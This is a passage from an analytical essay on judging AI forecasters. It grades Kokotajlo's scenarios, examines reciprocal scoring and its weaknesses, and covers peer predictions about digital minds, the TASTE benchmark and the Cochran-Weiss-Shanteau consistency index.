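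Detailed scenarios avoid this problem because they contain claims about every year and can be wrong in either direction. The best-known early one is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. He tried to make the story as realistic as he could, but he did not expect every detail to come true.

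*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's first three years. The grader, who did not write the scenario, picked 35 predictions and rated each for correctness, from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right), and for difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
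| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

For a story written in 2021, Kokotajlo's forecast seems very good. He expected that AI companies would earn enough to recoup their training costs and that the effort would shift from bigger models to letting models work longer before answering. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he dated them two years too late. He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024. His largest miss was expecting AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate worlds for different political groups.

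The grading is less solid. It took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The grader thought one of the worst predictions was that the hype would fade in 2024 as chatbot growth slowed, but a commenter found it "completely on the money". The only other forecaster in the comparison, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, scored lower, but his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average. The grader called this comparison somewhat unfair.

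Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had reasoned through the obvious next steps for the technology of the time, but "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He also thought his predictions about chip factories were too imprecise to judge properly, which is the problem Muehlhauser found in forecasts from the 1960s.

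### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a much more detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story then splits into two endings. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of the first nine months of its own scenario. It converts each numerical prediction into a pace. If a measure takes twelve months to reach a level that it reaches after six months in the scenario, the pace is 50%. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared and reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

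Overall, the project estimates that AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends on several choices. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in the project's own model, but at 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

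One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, so the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as its original estimate for early 2025. The project told a reader that this grade was arguably too harsh, since AI had made real progress in the meantime.

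By October 2026, Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected slower progress than the scenario describes. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later because they gave a lot of weight to later years. A pace somewhat below 100% is therefore compatible with good forecasts, but it makes the record harder to score because a scenario doesn't include probabilities for the alternatives.

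The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when someone checks it. FutureSearch (2026), a group of rival forecasters, studied AI 2027's models in early 2025 and concluded that progress would take longer. The AI 2027 forecasters moved towards this slower view during 2025, but two of them moved back in early 2026. FutureSearch now finds many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

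None of this tests the scenario's most important claims, which are about what happens once AI can do the research by itself. The grading measures how fast the world is moving through the scenario's events, but can't show whether they lead to either of its two endings. When Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 scenario should count in favour of AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thought the newer scenario was easier because it covers fewer years, but harder because it passes through more technological changes.

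### One success among many

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Participants were to write plausible future histories, criticise each other's and revise them (Kokotajlo, 2021, *Vignettes workshop*). The scenario became famous after much of it had come true. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

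When many people try, someone will probably do well by luck. If 50 people each write a scenario and each has a 5% chance of a result this good without any special skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

A successful forecast is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that one writer in 50 is skilled and has a 50% chance of success, while the others have a 5% chance. One success then raises the probability that a writer is skilled from 2% to 17%, and a second raises it to 67% if the two are independent. But if rapid progress in language models helped both forecasts, an unskilled writer who succeeded once was more likely to succeed again. If that chance was 30%, the second success raises the probability of skill only to 25%.

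*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that people who correctly predict an extreme event may be worse forecasters than those who missed it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose that cautious forecasters would predict a particular crash 2% of the time and overreacting ones 20% of the time. If there are equal numbers of both and the crash happens, ten out of eleven people who predicted it are overreactors. Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their argument in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts.

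This explanation doesn't fit Kokotajlo particularly well. His 2021 scenario was bold about chatbots and agents, but it had no self-driving cars and no visible effect of AI on economic growth by 2026. Someone who overreacts to every sign of progress would probably have predicted both the cars and the growth effect. AI 2027 is better evidence than the earlier scenario, because people knew whose forecast to watch before the results came in. Kokotajlo also placed in the top tenth of the AI Digest survey, so he is one of the few people with several good results on AI, though all of them come from a period of fast AI progress.

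A fair comparison would need other people's forecasts for the same years. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel’s median future)* (2021), Kokotajlo asked for something similar by challenging anyone who later used his errors against him to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021. This is a reasonable reply to critics, but it leaves out people who wrote scenarios they would now rather not show. Bullish forecasts fail too, and *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was about 37%.

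To include the failures, organisers would have to register all the participants in advance and keep every scenario. Someone other than the writers would turn each scenario into precise claims before the results were known. Each writer would give a probability for every claim, including those from rivals' scenarios, so that everyone answered the same questions. Graders would not know who had written what, and they would also score the forecasts of a simple rule that extends current trends. The same people would have to repeat the exercise at least once.

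The annual State of AI Report (2026) is the closest thing to a complete record so far. It has graded all 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Grading every prediction prevents cherry-picking, but the publisher grades itself, and without other forecasters or a simple rule for comparison, we can't tell whether a 48% success rate is good.

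A proper comparison would also be slow, since one started now with five-year forecasts would not produce results until the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028, more than three years before then, as Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's software engineers.

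## Scoring judges without waiting for outcomes

Even five-year forecasts about AI may resolve too late to show whom to trust. Some scores don't require an outcome, so researchers can get results within days and test people on the very judgment they care about, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. People earn a good intersubjective score by matching or predicting other people's judgments, and a good consistency score by judging the same case the same way twice.

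### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring is an intersubjective method for questions that will resolve late or never. As Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring*, it has four steps:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. They split them into two teams that don't communicate.
3. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
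4. The organisers pay each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game, a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Players have no reason to consult their own taste. Reciprocal scoring, by contrast, works only if forecasters do best by working out their own beliefs.

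Karger and colleagues argue for this with an example. Three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same answer to the pandemic question. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so that outcome is stable. The same is true of the other two answers, and the rules don't favour the most accurate one. But if one forecaster always does the serious modelling and the other two know it, those two can win only by giving the answer that modelling leads to, so they have to do it too.

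The argument depends on careful forecasters expecting other careful forecasters to reach the same answer. That is plausible for next month's oil price, but not for AI. After eight weeks of debate, the sceptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study still held very different views on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone predicting a panel's answer to that question would therefore need to know who is on it.

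A more general model makes the same weakness visible. Each forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight *α*, and about being close to the others' average, with weight *π*, which grows with the prize. The best answer is then

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

If forecasters have only their own independent and unbiased evidence, they have no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than their own, so honesty is the best strategy. In practice, most people who forecast AI have read the same well-known estimates and have a fair idea of what others will say. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is 30% and she expects the others to average 10%. If she cares equally about reporting her own estimate and winning the prize for matching the others, her best answer is 20%. If she cares three times as much about the prize, it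 is 15%.

### Collusion and other ways to cheat

Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the work. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues would keep team membership anonymous and monitor how forecasters reason about the questions. They would also use more than two teams and compare each forecast with the other teams' combined answer, or with the answers of randomly chosen members, so that a cheater would need friends on every team. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* doubts that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but adds that people can in theory cheat at any tournament and that most still work tolerably well.

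Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article that anyone could find, but not for the results of an unreleased AI model, which outsiders can't find however many of them look. An AI company employee who knew such results would often score better by forecasting as if they didn't know them.

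The method also requires good forecasters who know that the others are good. Astral Codex Ten notes that if a tournament contains many weak forecasters, strong ones will predict the answer they expect the weak ones to give, and everyone will converge on it. Superforecasters have earned this kind of trust on questions about the next year or so. For transformative AI, nobody knows which forecasters belong on the panel, and the score was supposed to help identify them.

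### A test over four weeks

In the first of their two studies, Karger and colleagues used questions whose answers would be known within four weeks, so that they could compare reciprocal scoring with scoring on outcomes. On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They gave five quantiles for each, as in the Forecasting Proficiency Test. The team excluded 195 people, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing or giving impossible answers.

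The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. In the second, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people would win by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in units of the control group's standard deviation, so lower numbers are better.

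| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match the panel (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality (outcome scoring) (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The gap between the two methods was 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Because outcome scoring improved on the control group by only 0.19, reciprocal scoring could have lost much of that benefit without the study detecting it.

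On the second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03), but the measure is flawed because it penalizes people for expressing uncertainty. It adds up the squared distance between each quantile and the outcome. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone whose quantiles were 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has an error of 1,125, while someone who wrongly claimed to be certain and said 80 five times has an error of only 125. The reciprocal group may have done worse simply because it expressed more uncertainty. On Indian Covid cases, its typical range was about 65,000 to 197,000, compared with about 74,000 to 158,000 in the group scored on outcomes.

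The reciprocal group doesn't seem to have predicted the panel of superforecasters particularly well. The superforecasters' median forecast was 180 earthquakes, while the reciprocal group's was 133 and that of the group scored on outcomes was 130. For Covid deaths in India, the three medians were 1,565, 2,464 and 2,406. Most people probably gave their own best guess under either rule. The organisers wanted this, but it means the study tested reciprocal scoring as a way to make people try. It didn't test whether individuals with high reciprocal scores are better forecasters, which researchers would need to know before using the scores to choose judges.

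### Questions about effects

Reciprocal scoring can also handle questions about what would change an outcome. A common approach is to ask for the probability of a catastrophe if a government passes a law and the probability if it doesn't, then subtract. Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to show why this can mislead, since governments are more likely to impose them when a pandemic is severe. Governments would likewise be more likely to pass an AI law when the risk from AI is severe.

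Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will prove dangerous. If it does, a licensing law has a 60% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If it doesn't, the law has a 10% chance of passing and would cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%. The law reduces the risk by a fifth in both cases. But a perfectly accurate forecaster would give these answers:

Risk if the law passes: (0.30 × 8% + 0.05 × 0.8%) / 0.35 = 7.0%.
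Risk if it does not: (0.20 × 10% + 0.45 × 1%) / 0.65 = 3.8%.

The law appears to almost double the risk because it is much more likely to pass when AI is dangerous. Karger and colleagues avoid this distortion by asking forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy at once, with everything else unchanged. No outcome can show whose answer to such a question was right, but the forecasters can still predict each other's answers.

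In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters, all with excellent records, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They worked alone for the first four days, then shared arguments within their teams. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Some of that agreement is automatic, since a combination should save at least as many lives as its parts, but this fixes the order of only a few pairs in the ranking.

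The two teams together expected that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research supports parts of the ranking. For example, the forecasters thought a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, and a study of 114 European regions found limits on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But they rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that even perfect agreement with the best later study wouldn't be very impressive, because forecasters could have found that study and reported its results.

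In the same tournament, the median forecast for American Covid deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These forecasts were far too low even though the forecasters had strong records, time to do research and a reward for predicting each other's forecasts. Nobody in the tournament was rewarded based on outcomes, so we can't tell whether that would have helped.

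In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from their beliefs, typically by about 15%. This is reassuring, though participants who had gamed the scoring might not have admitted it.

### Who predicts the others best

In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for distant years and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on how well they predicted the others' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute and Rose Hadshar give the figures for AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

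| Group | Median risk of catastrophe | Median risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict others' forecasts well also have better judgment, these figures are a reason to worry less about AI. That link is plausible because someone who understands why others disagree has probably considered more of the evidence. The institute and Hadshar also report some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do on long-range ones.

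But people may also have scored well because they knew the majority's opinion. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As the institute and Hadshar point out, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Knowing each other's opinions helps them in this tournament, but it is little evidence that they can forecast the year 2100.

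This explains the superforecasters' lead better than it explains the figures in the table. The best predictors gave extinction a lower probability than the median of either group, so they weren't just repeating what most people thought. People may also assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

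That habit could give people with low estimates higher scores even if their judgment is no better. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone guesses a number halfway between that and their own view. Someone who believes 0.1% guesses 0.55% and is off by 0.45 percentage points. Someone who believes 10% guesses 5.5% and is off by 4.5 points. Both people's beliefs differ from the median by a factor of ten, but if the score is based on squared distance in percentage points, the more worried person's penalty is 100 times as large. A score based on ratios would treat them more equally.

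Better judgment may not fully explain why people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. If it did, people who forecast the resolved questions more accurately should also have tended to give lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such link, but this is only moderate evidence because the resolved questions may measure skill poorly.

Researchers could learn more by scoring people only on how well they predict the views of the camp they disagree with. Worried experts would predict what sceptics think, and sceptics would predict what worried experts think. Karger and colleagues mention a similar idea for forecasts about China, in which people predict what each of four schools of thought would say. Such a test would reward understanding the other side, whichever side has more members, but it wouldn't show which side is right.

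### Experts on digital minds predict each other

Researchers have also used peer forecasts on when people will create digital minds, a question that may never resolve. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define these as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

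Participants also predicted their peers' answers about when digital minds would arrive and how widely the public would believe in them. Caviola and Saad then compared the accuracy of these predictions with what participants themselves expected. Peer predictions may be the only way to score anyone on this topic, because people might never agree that a computer system has experiences, even if it does. The participants expected society to be divided about it.

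With 67 people, though, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.12 in either direction, and a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant. The survey could therefore miss a modest link between predicting peers well and holding a particular view. The scores also depend on who took part, and Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Predicting this group well requires knowing how such people think, so a more sceptical group would have made different participants look skilled.

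Agreement is also limited evidence of expertise, because people can evidently reach the same answer without having the same knowledge. The survey's 67 participants gave 2050 as the median year by which digital minds would have a 50% chance of existing. In a separate survey that Caviola and Saad cite, AI researchers and members of the American public both gave the same median year, though the public presumably knows much less about AI and consciousness than the specialists do.

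### Agreement about research proposals

An intersubjective score works only if people agree to some extent, and the benchmark TASTE shows how hard that agreement can be to find. Unlike TasteVal, which scores research by its results, TASTE covers AI safety proposals that nobody has carried out, so Baig and colleagues relied on people's opinions. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.

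Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, so agreement reached in a pair's discussion couldn't raise the measured rate of agreement.

Overall, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, when chance alone would produce about 50%. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could easily be chance, as there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The improvement from 53% overall before discussion to 68% among confident judgments afterward therefore depended on leaving out judgments that researchers were less sure of, which were more than four fifths of the total.

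For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs, and limited each proposal to ten appearances. Before that limit, one proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. They could check 85 of them, which gave an estimated agreement of 77% with a margin of error of about nine points. The estimate combines scores from different people because often no single researcher outside the discussion had judged both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

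These choices make sense for testing whether AI models share researchers' opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those opinions on 60% of the pairs. The benchmark would be much less useful for testing which researcher has the best judgment, because selecting for agreement removes the disputed cases. An exceptional researcher would stand out in those cases by seeing promise or problems that others miss. Similarly, a chess test that included only positions with an obvious best move would identify beginners but couldn't distinguish a master from a grandmaster.

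The loss would be greater for judgments about AI futures. Most informed people would agree that a catastrophe is more likely if companies ignore safety than if they take it seriously. A test of such comparisons would have high agreement but leave out how likely a catastrophe is, which is what people want to know. Agreed answers can also be wrong, as the majority votes in Wen and colleagues' study showed.

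### Judging the same case twice

Consistency scores avoid the majority altogether. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure in 2003 that needs only one person's answers. They reasoned that a good judge must be able to tell different cases apart and must also judge the same case similarly each time. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, is

variation between different cases / variation when the same case comes up again.

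For example, a judge reads four scenarios about how companies and governments might handle advanced AI and rates the risk of catastrophe in each, from 0 to 100. A few weeks later, the judge rates the same scenarios again.

| Scenario | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| D | 70 | 68 | 69 |

The average of all eight ratings is 40. To get the variation between scenarios, take each scenario's squared distance from 40, add these up, multiply by the number of ratings per scenario and divide by the number of scenarios minus one:

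2 × (29² + 11² + 11² + 29²) / 3 ≈ 1,283.

The two ratings of each scenario differ by 2, so each scenario contributes 2²/2 = 2. The average over the four scenarios is therefore 2, and the index is 1,283/2, or about 641. A less reliable judge might rate the scenarios 10, 30, 50 and 70 the first time and 40, 20, 60 and 30 the second. This judge's index is about 1.5, close to what someone would typically get by answering at random.

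Suppose that A is the most dangerous scenario and D the safest. The first judge has then ranked all four in reverse order, but the index is still 641 because the calculation doesn't use the right answer. It would also be 641 if the judge had divided every rating by ten. Two people could therefore get the same score even if one thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as the other does, and much of the dispute about AI risk is about how large the danger is. Someone who rated each scenario by the number of words in its description would be perfectly consistent and get an infinitely high score.

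Weiss and Shanteau accept this. They defend the index on the grounds that a high score is necessary for expertise, though not sufficient, which makes the index useful for ruling people out. If a judge gives a scenario a 10% risk of catastrophe one week and 40% the next, although nothing has happened in between, others have good reason to discount both numbers.

Even as a necessary condition, the index can mislead. If all the scenarios are about equally dangerous, a good judge will rate them similarly and get a low score. Researchers should therefore compare people only on the same scenarios, and choose ones that clearly differ in how dangerous they are. The time between the two ratings also matters, because people may remember their answers after a day, but after six months AI may have changed so much that a good judge should give different ones. Researchers could shorten the gap by using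 many scenarios and shuffling their order, which would make answers harder to remember.

The evidence that the index detects expertise is mixed. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* applies it to three earlier studies of experts, including one on auditors, and argues that it gave new insights in each. In simulated air traffic control, Shanteau and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of aircraft increased and rose with training, as a measure of skill should. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and scores were unrelated to flying experience.

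The index may have failed to detect the pilots' expertise, or flying experience may not make people better at judging weather risks, just as therapists' long experience didn't make them better at helping patients. Comparing the ratings with accident records might show which explanation is right for pilots, but there are no such records for transformative AI.

### When the consensus is wrong

A group can agree on a wrong answer, as forecasters have about AI. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts thought AI very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, but it did. Anyone who had thought it likely, and had assumed that other careful forecasters would too, would have been right about AI but got a poor reciprocal score. The XPT at least let participants record their own forecast separately. If one number had served as both their own forecast and their prediction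 of other people's, reciprocal scoring would have encouraged anyone who disagreed with the majority to move towards it.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee truth, since teams may share misconceptions. They call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and intersubjective scores the silver standard, and say that researchers should treat intersubjective scores warily. They answer the objection by noting that researchers can check these scores on questions that do resolve. If people with high reciprocal scores also forecast real events well, the scores deserve some trust on questions where no outcome is available.

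Karger and colleagues suggest "shadowing", in which organisers pair every question about an outcome with one about what other forecasters will say. As the outcomes arrive after one year, two years and so on, researchers can see how quickly the link between the two scores weakens. Karger and colleagues expect forecasts made under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones, because people who get feedback within days will take more care than those who must wait ten or twenty years. Their experiment covered less than four weeks, so this remains a prediction.

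Risk analysts who consult panels of experts have long used a similar check. In dozens of panels, researchers at Delft University of Technology included questions from the experts' own field for which they could obtain the true answers, and scored each expert on them. The method assumes that experts who do well on these questions will also do well on the rest. This assumption is more plausible when both sets of questions are about how pollution spreads, for example, than when one is about next year's AI benchmarks and the other is about human extinction.

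The choice of questions for such a check matters as much as their number. When the majority is right, predicting the majority is the same as predicting the outcome. If a panel is right on 90 of 100 questions, someone who copies it will be right 90% of the time, and reciprocal scores will seem to measure skill. To test whether they do, researchers should see whether people with high scores noticed that the panel was wrong on the other ten questions.

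The XPT offers a small test of this kind, because the typical forecaster was badly wrong about four AI results that are now known. Researchers could check whether the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave those results a higher probability than most participants did. Four results with a common cause aren't enough to establish a link, but more questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can measure how well the 2022 reciprocal scores predicted accuracy eight years ahead.
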